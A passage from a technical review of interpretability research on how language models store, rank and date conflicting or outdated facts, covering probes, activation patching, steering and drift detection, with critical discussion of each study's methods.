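A model could handle outdated facts better if it kept some record of when it learned them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found such a record in Llama-3.2-1B. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a meaningless alias so that the model could not rely on what it already knew, and divided the people into six groups. They then trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each.

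After the last stage, a linear probe on the hidden states could distinguish people in the first group from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy. The people it was tested on were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised their groups. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. The six groups' average hidden states lay roughly along a line in the order of training. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and, with about 85% accuracy, in Llama-3.1-8B.

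Further tests show that this is not a simple clock:

- Training on an earlier group again, as a seventh stage, moved that group to the most recent end of the line. The signal therefore depends on when the model last saw something, not when it first did.
- Fifteen passes through a group instead of five moved it further towards the recent end, so the signal also reflects the amount of training.
- Aliases that the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the newest ones. A direction that separated seen from unseen aliases also put the six groups in order.

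The last result suggests a link with the known-name features of the previous section. A recent fact may look recent partly because it is more familiar. But the model's confidence alone does not explain the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose examples from early and late training so that the two sets matched on seven measures of the model's output, including its entropy. At most word positions, a probe trained on these examples did about as well as one trained on a random selection of the same size.

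They then trained the model on all six groups mixed together. After 30 passes, the probe could still separate the first group from the sixth, but its accuracy had fallen to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes and then levelled off. Since large models train on mixed text, any such signal in them may be similarly faint.

The model could also learn to report this information. The researchers trained a version in two stages, then fine-tuned it on some of the aliases to say which stage each came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the other aliases. This shows that the model can use the signal in its own computations, but only after being trained to do so.

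No facts conflicted in any of these experiments. Each alias had one consistent set of facts, so the results identify a signal that a model could use to favour newer facts, but don't show that it does. In the case of the two coaches, the team appears in both old and new text, so the model would need to date each answer, and the evidence that it could is much weaker. One variant comes closer to this case. The researchers put every person in both stages but asked different questions about them in each, such as birth dates in one and occupations in the other. Probes then identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed the signal entirely.

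Even a clear time signal may have no effect unless training rewards its use. *Engram Injection* (2026) trained an add-on to a model on 25 pairs of old and new values. With only a tag showing their order, the add-on scored 0.30 out of 1 for favouring the new value after the change. An extra training objective that directly rewarded ranking the right value higher raised the score to 0.82, even without the tag. These results come from only two runs of each version.

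### Two biographies in the last layers

Pham and colleagues looked for where in a model the two versions of a fact compete. Their training text included the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies and another 1,000 people with one biography each. They also trained a matched copy of each model on a single biography for all 2,000 people. The two copies started from the same weights, so differences between them should come mainly from the contradictions.

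The researchers used the logit lens, which turns the hidden states of earlier layers into word probabilities by applying the model's final step to them. They then calculated the entropy of those probabilities at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the two copies fell together through the middle layers and diverged only at about layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the conflict-free copy but rose towards 1 bit in the other. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so the rise is consistent with the model's probability being divided between two rival names. The other three models showed a similar pattern near their final layers.

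Pham and colleagues infer that the model selects an answer early and that the conflicting one arises only in the last layers. The readings show only that this method first detects the conflict there. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, whose hidden states may hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode. Information about both universities could be present at layer 30 without showing up in the probabilities.

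GPT-2 XL also has the least closely matched copies. For people with one biography in both training sets, its two copies gave the same top answer 86% of the time, compared with 100% for the other three models.

### Changing which answer wins

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model can affect its answer. For example, an invented person's biographies might name universities 1 and 2, and the model might answer 2. Patching within the model copies activity from a prompt about another person, whose only biography names university 1. Patching between models takes the activity from the conflict-free copy, whose training data names only university 1 for the invented person, as it processes the original prompt. This avoids differences between the two people. In both cases, the patch succeeds if the answer switches from 2 to 1.

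The researchers patched only attention, and only at the last word of the prompt. They tried whole attention layers, then, for each person, the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the winning answer. The table shows how often patching between models succeeded. For whole layers, it gives the result for the best layer.

| Model | Whole layer, invented people | 30 heads, invented people | Whole layer, real entities | 30 heads, real entities |
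|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 68.1% | 14.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 80.5% | 42.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 97.8% | 30.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 35.4% |

A layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, so the two interventions are about the same size. The heads did better in every case, but they could come from several layers, which may account for some of the advantage. Patching only the five strongest heads in a layer worked less well than patching the whole layer. The choice between the answers therefore seems to depend on many heads spread over several layers.

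The most effective layers were close to the end in all four models, in line with the entropy readings. Studies of edited and further-trained models also point to late layers. The edits that Holmov and colleagues studied worked by making later layers attend too much to the new answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model of Churina and colleagues, patching restored the true answer most often at layers 29 to 36 of 36. However, any such test favors changes near the end, because few later layers remain to dilute or correct them.

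Patching between models has another weakness as evidence about conflict. The patched activity comes from a model that has stored only one answer, so it might push the output towards that answer even if the receiving model never stored it. A different intervention avoids this problem by using only the conflicted model's own activity. It runs the model once to record the heads that contribute most to the losing answer, then runs it again with the activity of those heads multiplied by five. The losing answer then won for 84–99% of the invented people, which is strong evidence that the model was already computing that answer but a stronger signal outweighed it.

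### Why real entities were harder

Patching between models and amplifying the losing answer both worked less well on real entities, with amplification succeeding in 48–78% of cases. These tests used DynamicQA, a set of questions about real people and events. The entities were real, but Pham and colleagues created the conflicts by adding passages with a false answer in place of the true one. The models' original training data probably included many of these entities in contexts that nobody controlled, so even the "conflict-free" copy may have contained competing answers.

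The researchers also compared the 30 heads that contributed most to one answer with the 30 that contributed most to the other. Many heads were on both lists. Depending on the model, 7 to 14 heads per list supported only one of the answers for invented people, and 5 to 11 did for real entities. Having fewer heads specific to each answer makes it harder to strengthen one answer without also strengthening the other.

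Natural conflicts may differ in other ways too. All the conflicts in the study came from 20 to 40 passes of extra training on short biographies, whereas a model ordinarily picks up a contradiction from scattered pages over a long period, with different wordings and unequal support for each side. Pham and colleagues concentrated on attention because it showed the larger contributions in GPT-2 XL's later layers. They left largely untested the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every word position separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks play a large role in storing facts, so the study's results are better evidence about how competing answers reach the output than about where the model stores them.

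### No general conflict circuit so far

If models had a dedicated mechanism for handling contradictions, the same heads should matter in conflicts about many different people. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the 1,000 conflicts. They found 5 in GPT-2 XL, 14 in OPT-2.7B, 24 in Qwen3-4B and 27 in Llama-3.2-1B. Patching these shared heads changed the answer for 5%, 33%, 52% and 47% of the invented people, respectively, and for 3–29% of the real entities. Patching heads chosen separately for each case changed the answer more often throughout.

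Pham and colleagues conclude that a universal circuit is unlikely, and that separate circuits probably retrieve each answer, with the stronger signal determining the output. But they acknowledge that their search was coarse, and success rates of around half in Qwen and Llama show that some heads matter for many people. These may simply be the heads that supply the names of universities and companies, whether or not the facts conflict.

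The search could also have missed components that register the disagreement without favouring either answer, because it selected heads for how much they raised the probability of one of the two answers. The rise in entropy doesn't show that such components exist, because weak knowledge would raise entropy too, and the study had no weakly known people for comparison. A fairer test would include people whose university appeared only once or twice in the training text. If a probe could separate them from the people with conflicting facts when the entropy of the answers was the same, the model would have to represent something about the conflict beyond its own uncertainty.

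## When a model gives an outdated answer, is the newer fact missing or outvoted?

A model that names the former coach, A, may not have stored the name of the newer coach, B, or it may have stored both names and ranked A higher. In the first case, the model needs new information. In the second, a better question, such as one that mentions the year, might be enough to get the newer answer. Hossain and colleagues tried to tell the two cases apart in four base models, which have had no further training as assistants: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

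The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each change, they scored the older and newer names after an undated question ("Who is the head coach of...?") and after one with a date in the newer holder's term ("As of 2021, who was the head coach of...?"). Each name's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, so that long and short names could be compared.

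A record counts as a "parametric temporal conflict" if it meets two conditions:

1. After the undated question, the older name scores higher.
2. After the dated question, the newer name scores higher. (The formal definition asks for a much higher probability, but the counts include any lead.)

A filter then removes records where the model doesn't seem to know the newer name even with the date. A name passes if its tokens have an average log-probability of at least −3, or about 5% per token. This threshold is easy to meet because the later tokens of a name are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. A three-token name whose tokens had probabilities of 0.2%, 30% and 90% would pass, even though the model would produce the whole name only about once in 1,900 attempts.

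The "newer" name is sometimes outdated too. One record pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande as France's head of state. Hollande left office in 2017, so both names are wrong answers to the undated question, and the scoring does not include the right one.

### Few outdated preferences qualify

After the undated question, the older name scored higher in 53–54% of the records for every model. That is close to what would happen by chance if a model knew neither name. Such ignorance was probably common, since even after the dated question, the newer name failed the filter in 72% of the records for the smallest model and 34% for Llama.

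Of the records that passed the filter, 4.1% were conflicts in Qwen-1.5B, 7.1% in Qwen-7B, 8.5% in Mistral and 10.3% in Llama. The table compares these verified conflicts with all records in which the older name scored higher. It also shows how often the date changed the preference in each direction before filtering. The rate of switches to the older name can be derived from the other published rates.

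| Model | Date switched preference to newer name | Date switched preference to older name | Verified conflicts | Share of all outdated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 101 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 1.6% | 248 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6.0% | 2.3% | 481 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 2.8% | 596 | 13% |

Adding a date from the newer holder's term switched Qwen-1.5B's preference to the older name almost as often as to the newer one. In many of these records, the model's initial preference may have been so slight that any rewording could reverse it. If accidental switches were equally common in both directions, they would account for roughly four-fifths of Qwen-1.5B's switches to the newer name, but less than half of those in the other three models.

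Hossain and colleagues have therefore shown that the newer name was available, by their own standard, for only 2–13% of the outdated preferences. The models may also have stored the newer name in the remaining cases, since one wording of a date cue may fail to bring it out. Similarly, the models that Xia and colleagues tested failed to produce words until they had the first letter.

Some of the conflicts are probably genuine. They were most common for heads of state, at 7–24% of records before filtering, and the training text is likely to include a great deal about both the old and the new leader of a country. In the three larger models, conflicts were also most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later knowledge cutoff, had many for 2022–2024 too. This is the expected pattern if the training text ended before many pages mentioned the newer name.

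Mistral and Llama also shared 193 conflicts, and the two Qwen models shared 38. Both overlaps are about five times the number expected by chance, given how many conflicts each model had. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the recency of the training data matters more than the model family, because the first overlap is so much larger, but Mistral and Llama each had more conflicts to share.

### Testing the claim that the newer fact is present

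Hossain and colleagues next tried several ways of changing the preference in the verified conflicts. The table shows how often the newer name was preferred.

| Model | "In 2021:" before the question | Instruction to give the current fact | Patching | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
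| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

They cite the first column as evidence that the newer fact is "present, not missing". However, the test includes only records on which another date cue ("As of 2021") had already worked, so much of this success follows from how the records were selected. The failures are more informative. Rewording the date cue made it fail in 19–39% of cases, which is surprising if the newer fact is securely stored and merely outvoted.

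Asking for the current fact was much less effective than giving a date, and in Mistral and Llama it was less effective than a random change to the hidden states. To follow that instruction, a model needs some record of which name is newer. The trace of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found was faint after mixed training, so that record may be weak.

The patching results have the same selection problem, because the patched hidden states came from the last token of the dated run, which by definition favoured the newer name in every case. In Llama, patching worked best at the last layer, where copying the hidden state is close to copying the prediction itself. The layer at which patching starts to work is more informative. Patching had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers, then its effect rose sharply to a plateau, which began at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral and layer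 22 of 28 in both Qwen models. The date's influence on the choice between the names therefore reaches the last token only in the later layers.

Steering is a better test of whether the models represent the preference consistently, because it applies one direction to many records. The researchers averaged the difference between the dated and undated hidden states for each type of office and added that average to the undated run. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. The steering direction did much better than the random vector in the Qwen models, but its lead was only 5 percentage points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. The random vector changed the preference in 18–31% of cases, which also suggests that the two names' scores were often close.

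Hossain and colleagues also tested directions built without the test subjects, which changed 32–54% of the conflicts. A direction built from a simple contrast between conflicts and records where the model preferred the newer name did about as well. Adding the original direction at layer 2 or 3, where patching did almost nothing, worked at least as well as adding it at the best patching layer. The researchers therefore claim that the direction matters, not that the preference is located in one layer.

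All these results come from scoring just two names against each other. When the models wrote their own answers to the same kind of undated question, they gave the older name 0–10% of the time and the newer one 0–21%. Many answers named nobody, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." With the date added, the models gave the newer name only 1–15% of the time. Base models often fail to answer questions directly, so these low rates don't refute the scoring results, but they leave open how often an assistant's outdated answers have this cause.

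Other work also finds that dates help on average but not reliably. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters on 2,003 facts that had stopped being true before 2021. They checked whether the right answer was more probable after a date when it was true than after one when it wasn't. The five best models passed 72–83% of these comparisons. But the most consistent model, the chat version of Gemma 2 27B, passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts, a strict standard because each fact had on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates. Dates were also unreliable for the add-on in *Engram Injection*, which scored only 0.38 out of 1 for preferring the new value when given a date but no other help. The score rose to 0.675 with 100 pairs of values instead of 25.

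### How a year selects an answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give stronger evidence that models store competing answers. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and kept a fact only if the model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers. The Ronaldo fact would qualify if, for example, the model answered Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

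The researchers blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt and found two routes by which it affects the answer:

- **Through the name.** In the early and middle layers, attention carries information about the year to Ronaldo's name. Copying the hidden state at the end of the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt made Real Madrid more probable and Juventus less so, with little effect on his teams from other years.
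- **Directly to the end of the prompt.** From the middle layers onward, attention also carries information about the year to the last word. Feed-forward networks in the upper layers then turn it into a preference for one team. When the researchers held the output of these networks fixed, the information had almost no effect.

The separate gains from the two routes summed to within 7% of the gain from having both. Both routes contributed on most prompts, but the name route mattered more for political offices and the direct route for sports teams. The late step in the direct route fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that patching the last token works only in later layers.

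In earlier work, *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) traced which parts of a model mattered for dated prompts, such as "In 1999, the president of South Korea was", and which mattered for facts that don't change. A few attention heads, which they called temporal heads, appeared in nearly all the circuits for dated facts but in none of those for unchanging facts. They found two in Llama-2-7B-chat and one each in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini. In Llama, the heads also had some influence when the prompt identified the year indirectly, as the year of the Athens Olympics.

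Disabling them reduced the average score on dated facts, which is based on the probability of the right answer, while other abilities hardly changed:

| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29.7 to 25.6 | 61.8 to 61.7 | 55.4 to 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 22.4 to 19.8 | 62.7 to 62.6 | 49.7 to 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 to 26.0 | 59.8 to 60.6 | 46.8 to 46.2 |

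With the heads disabled, Llama more often favoured a South Korean president from a different year. But the models kept most of their ability to answer questions that specify a year, so these heads can't be the only components that use the year.

Park and colleagues also changed an answer by strengthening one of the heads. They recorded its output on prompts where Llama recalled the right person for a given year, then added that output to a prompt where the model had confused the year. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. Their example of a source prompt is about South Korea, so the added output probably conveyed the year rather than Medvedev's name. If so, the model had already stored Medvedev as a possible answer.

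Niwa and colleagues found that some other year-sensitive heads matter little. They selected the heads whose attention to the person's name changed most with the year, and removed what those heads carried from the name to the end of the prompt. This changed the top prediction in 2–5% of cases, compared with 8–12% for a matched random set. Removing the heads most sensitive to the relation, such as "played for", changed it in 52–67%. The name's hidden state already reflects the year by the time these heads read it. The test doesn't rule out a role for the heads that Park and colleagues identified, which seem to help connect the year to the name in the first place.

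Attention heads are also only part of the process. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) uses transcoders to examine the feed-forward networks of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input rather than to reconstruct a hidden state. In Gemma, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active for every year tested. Others responded to a particular period, including one that responded to text about the coronavirus pandemic.

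Reversing the activity of the 31 general features made Gemma's answers to dated questions much worse. F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, fell from 90–93 out of 100 to 30–49. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 74–83. Names from other years also became more probable, so the answers did not simply revert to those that Gemma gave without a date.

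### Steering towards a year

If a written year can bring out a stored answer, adding the year directly to the hidden states might do the same. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song tested this in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran a short phrase such as "2022" through the model, recorded the hidden states at one or more layers, and multiplied them by a constant. They added the result at the same layers while the model processed an undated question. In some versions they also subtracted the hidden states for the word "recent". Steering towards 2022 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's answer about Japan's current prime minister from Yoshihide Suga to Fumio Kishida, who held the office that year.

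The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models, using the best steering setting for each.

| Questions and target year | No date | Year in the question | Steering, no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government, 2010 | 18–20 | 45–56 | 53–63 |
| Heads of government, 2020 | 43–55 | 60–68 | 61–69 |
| 9,000 questions on many subjects, 2022 | 10–13 | 11–16 | 12–19 |

The first row is good evidence that newer names can outvote older ones. When the question gave no year, the models seldom named the leaders of 2010, but steering or a written year often got them to do so. Their scores for 2020 were higher without either, so they favoured recent leaders by default. An outvoted answer can evidently be older or newer than the one the model gives.

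Steering's small lead over writing the year in the prompt is less certain, because the researchers tried many layers and phrases and reported the best results. On the broad set of questions, most answers were still wrong under every method. Even fine-tuning the models to answer for 2022 gave scores of only 12–18. Either the models had not stored most of the correct answers, or none of the methods could retrieve them.

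Steering a single layer of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models worked only between about layers 4 and 14. This broadly agrees with the early steering results of Hossain and colleagues, and may mean that a year added by steering has to pass through much of the same later processing as a year written in the prompt.

A general year vector probably has a limited effect. Niwa and colleagues estimated how a year changes the hidden states of other people's names and applied that change to the person in the question. This reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect of using that person's own hidden state for the year, so most of the change was specific to the person. Amplifying year features in Gemma also had weak effects in the 2026 study by Govindan and colleagues. It raised F1 on undated questions from 2–9 to 9–21, compared with 15–42 when the year was written in the question.

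### A failed detector

Hossain and colleagues could apply their steering direction to the records with conflicts because they had already compared answers to dated and undated questions. The direction also changed the preferred name in 15–22% of cases when it was applied to other records. Using it safely would therefore require a way to recognise conflicts from the undated question alone.

The researchers trained a linear probe to detect these conflicts from hidden states at the layer where patching worked best, and tested it on subjects absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.47 for Qwen-1.5B, 0.57 for Qwen-7B, 0.66 for Mistral and 0.60 for Llama. An earlier version scored 0.60 to 0.69, but records about the same subject appeared in both its training and test data. At the most permissive threshold used for steering, the new probe detected only 3–23% of the conflicts. Steering only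 the records it flagged produced the newer name in 3–8% of conflicts, compared with 32–54% when the researchers steered all records.

The probe seems to have learned, in part, which offices tend to produce conflicts. In Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29% of the other records about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, compared with 6–13% for the remaining offices.

Hidden states may still carry a sign of a conflict even though the probe failed. It had only 123 to 399 conflicts per model to learn from, and some of those were probably near-ties that the date had tipped by accident. No probe could learn to predict such accidents, which seem to have been most common in Qwen-1.5B, where the probe did worst. The probe also had to separate conflicts from a mixture of other records, some with names the model had barely learned, some with a newer name it already ranked first, and others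 with an older name that stayed ahead even with the date. A single direction may not separate conflicts from all of these, even if it could separate them from ignorance alone.

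## Can a model register that a fact has probably changed since its training?

Hossain and colleagues studied conflicts involving changes that were described in a model's training text. The training text of our fourth hypothetical model doesn't mention B, who took over as coach after the cutoff, so no analysis of the model's weights can recover B's name. At most, the model could hold evidence that A has probably left. Its training text may have included reports that the team replaces its coach every other year, that A had already been there for five years, or that A planned to leave.

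Elbadry and colleagues give a real example of this last kind. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, and it answered Wolf instead of Shapiro. Shapiro took office in January 2023, four months after the cutoff they use for this model. But Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, so articles from before the cutoff would have mentioned that Wolf's second term was ending and that Shapiro was running to succeed him.

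*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) proposes that if an answer became true at time *t* and facts of its kind last for *d* years, it is probably outdated after *t* + *d*. If a team's coach started in 2020 and the job usually lasts three years, an answer naming that coach is doubtful from 2023 on. For simplicity, the experiments left out the start date and compared *d* with the time since the training data ended. Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a small language model, to estimate *d* from a sentence stating the fact. Its estimates were within three years of the truth for 65% of time-dependent facts from real search queries, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. So a model can predict a good deal about how long a fact will stay true from its wording alone.

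### Changeable and unchanging facts

Language models represent whether a kind of fact tends to change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on six 7-billion-parameter models from the LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon families to separate changeable facts, such as which team a footballer plays for, from fixed ones, such as where someone was born. The probes were 74–89% accurate on kinds of fact that were not in their training data. A classifier given only the words of the question templates was 60–64% accurate, so wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

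A model's uncertainty is a weak guide to whether an answer is likely to change over time. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured the uncertainty of 11 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 400 questions, half of them with answers that change. The correlation between uncertainty and changeability was only 0.17 to 0.35. A small classifier that read only the question identified changeable questions in seven languages with an F1 score of 0.906 out of 1. A probe that seems to detect that a fact has changed since training may therefore be detecting only that the question is a changeable one.

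### A probe for drift

Elbadry and colleagues built a dataset of 3,511 questions about 1,342 Wikidata facts. The facts concern heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners, and each question asks about a particular year from 2010 to 2026. A question counts as drifted for a model if the right answer for that year is someone who took over after the model's cutoff, regardless of what the model answers.

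They trained a linear probe for each of six chat models to predict this label from the hidden state at the first token of the model's answer. All questions about one fact were either in the training set or in the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing that a particular club had changed its coach. But it could still use the year in the question to predict the label, since a model whose training text ended in 2022 could easily be out of date about 2026 but not about 2014. They therefore repeated the test using only years after each model's cutoff.

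| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff | Invented answers among wrong answers to drifted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 52% |
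| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 | 73% |

The control lowered the average from 0.96 to 0.87. (An earlier version of the paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, reported 0.83 to 0.95 for the controlled test, but it used whichever layer did best. The later figures come from layers chosen on the training facts alone.) The year still carries some information after the control, because a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024. But in a separate test on five of the models, removing the year and similar words from the questions lowered the average only from 0.919 to 0.881. Most of the information the probe uses must therefore concern the post or its holder rather than how much time has passed.

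Existing methods did far worse at finding drifted questions. Methods based on the model's output, such as entropy and semantic entropy, averaged AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54, and hidden-state methods designed to detect errors, uncertainty or inconsistency averaged 0.53 to 0.56. Elbadry and colleagues attribute most of the gap to outdated answers that the models gave confidently.

The last column of the table suggests another reason for the correctness methods' low scores. Most wrong answers to drifted questions were names that matched no recorded holder, rather than outdated answers. The models did little better on questions that had not drifted, getting only 8–24% of them right over the whole dataset. A perfect detector of wrong answers would rank a drifted question above an unchanged one that the model got right, but would rank the two equally if the model got both wrong. If the later years had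 the same mix of answers, its AUROC for drift would be only 0.54 to 0.62. The correctness methods' scores are therefore close to what a perfect detector of wrong answers would get, so they don't show that these methods are especially bad at detecting outdated facts.

Entropy partly separates outdated answers from right ones. On average, 31% of outdated answers had lower entropy than the median right answer, whereas half would have if they were given with as much confidence as right ones.

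### Does the model encode drift separately?

Elbadry and colleagues also argue that the models encode drift separately from correctness and uncertainty. They trained probes for all three and compared the directions of the probes' weights. The drift probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the other two, with cosine similarities of at most 0.08 in absolute value.

This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions. Llama-2's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.15, although the two properties are clearly related. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and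 the two probes' scores correlated at −0.13 to −0.40.

Removing directions from the hidden states is a stronger test. The researchers trained a probe for correctness, deleted the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had removed ten directions. They then retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.006, and by at most 0.005 when they removed ten uncertainty directions instead. If the drift probe had relied on a few directions that carry correctness or uncertainty, its AUROC should have fallen much more.

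However, the test is not very sensitive. Correctness and uncertainty are related, yet removing directions for either one changed the AUROC of the other's probe by at most 0.020. A hidden state can carry the same information in many directions, so a new probe may still find it after ten of several thousand are deleted.

A simpler comparison shows some overlap. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for unchanged questions from the average for drifted ones, and did the same for correctness and uncertainty. The resulting drift direction had absolute cosines of 0.09 to 0.60 with the other two, the largest being with uncertainty in Llama-2. Elbadry and colleagues argue that models answer most drifted questions wrongly, so a difference in averages also picks up signs of error, whereas a trained probe can ignore features that don't help it predict its label. This explanation is reasonable,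 but it implies that drifted questions do, on average, look more uncertain inside the model.

Together, the tests support the modest claim that the hidden states contain information about drift beyond what the correctness and uncertainty directions contain. Hidden states that encoded only how often each post changes hands could pass the same tests, because how often a club replaces its coach has little to do with whether the model knows who the coach is.

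### How far does the rate of change explain the signal?

Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a formula that uses only a post's history before the cutoff. If the post changed hands *ρ* times a year and the question concerns a date *T* years after the cutoff, the estimated chance of a change is

1 − e^(−*ρT*)

For a club that changed its coach six times in 12 years, *ρ* is 0.5 changes per year, so the chance that the coach has changed after two years is 63%. For a central bank that changed its governor once in 12 years, the chance of a new governor after two years is 15%.

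The table shows the average AUROC over the six models. All but the last row cover the 92% of questions about posts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff.

| Questions | Rate of change | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coaches | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chairpersons | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owners | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four together | 0.709 | 0.905 |
| No recorded change before the cutoff | 0.500 | 0.777 |

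The formula, which uses no information from the model, beat every method based on correctness or uncertainty, and the probe beat the formula. The probe also worked for posts with no recorded change, which the formula can't rank because it gives them all zero chance of changing. The hidden states evidently predict drift better than the past rate of change does.

But the formula is a weak baseline. It assumes that a coach who arrived last week is as likely to leave as one in a tenth season, and it ignores term limits, planned departures and the start date in Zhang and Choi's rule. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled questions, while the formula was not trained at all. Part of the probe's lead may come from learning which kinds of post change most, since the lead shrinks from 0.196 over all questions to an average of 0.139 within each kind. A fairer baseline would be a classifier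 trained on the same labels, using the text of the question and everything on record about the post at the cutoff. If the probe still outperformed that classifier by a wide margin, it would have to be using less obvious information.

The researchers extended the test to 18 kinds of fact. When they left one kind out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when the training data included all the kinds. This gives the probe some support, because it can rank facts within a category missing from its training data and hasn't merely learned that football clubs change coaches more often than companies change owners.

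The signal also seems to depend on how much dated text about a post exists. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the names of a post's holders appear near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The AUROC rose from 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions to 0.945 for the quarter with the most. We would expect this if the models had learned term lengths and planned departures from their training text. However, none of the six models was trained on Dolma, and posts with more mentions are also more famous, so a model may have clearer information of every kind about them. The trace of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found could also contribute, by marking a holder's name as something learned long ago.

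### One question, two models

If the probe only reads properties of the question, it should give similar results for any model. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues used facts that changed between two models' cutoffs. For example, if a team's coach arrived in 2023, the fact changed after Llama-2's training text ended in September 2022, but before Qwen-2.5's ended in June 2024. They gave both models the same question and compared their probes' scores. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score ranged from 0.975 to 0.998.

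Both models received the same questions, so one fixed property of the question cannot explain both scores. But each model has its own probe, and the training labels differ: the matched facts are labelled as drifted for Llama-2's probe and as unchanged for Qwen's. The scores could therefore differ because the probes learned to classify similar hidden states differently.

This is a particular concern if the probes were trained on the matched facts. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen uses 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of Llama-2's 1,994 post-cutoff questions would be only about 400. Most of the 985 questions therefore came from the training data, unless the researchers scored every fact with a probe that had not been trained on it, as they did in some other experiments. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise the labels of its training facts, which would produce nearly perfect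 results like these even if the two models represented the facts in the same way.

To tell whether the labels or the models cause the difference, one could train two probes on Llama-2 alone, one with labels for a 2022 cutoff and the other with labels for a 2024 cutoff, and score only new facts. If the first probe still gave higher scores to facts that changed in 2023, almost as reliably as before, the labels would explain the difference. If the gap mostly disappeared, the difference would lie in the models, most likely because of their training data. Llama-2's data, which ran to September 2022, described a coach who had held the job for years, while Qwen's also covered the arrival of a successor.

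### Outdated or invented?

Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe on drifted questions only, to separate outdated answers from invented ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the six models. This suggests that a model's hidden states differ between recalling a real former coach and making up a name.

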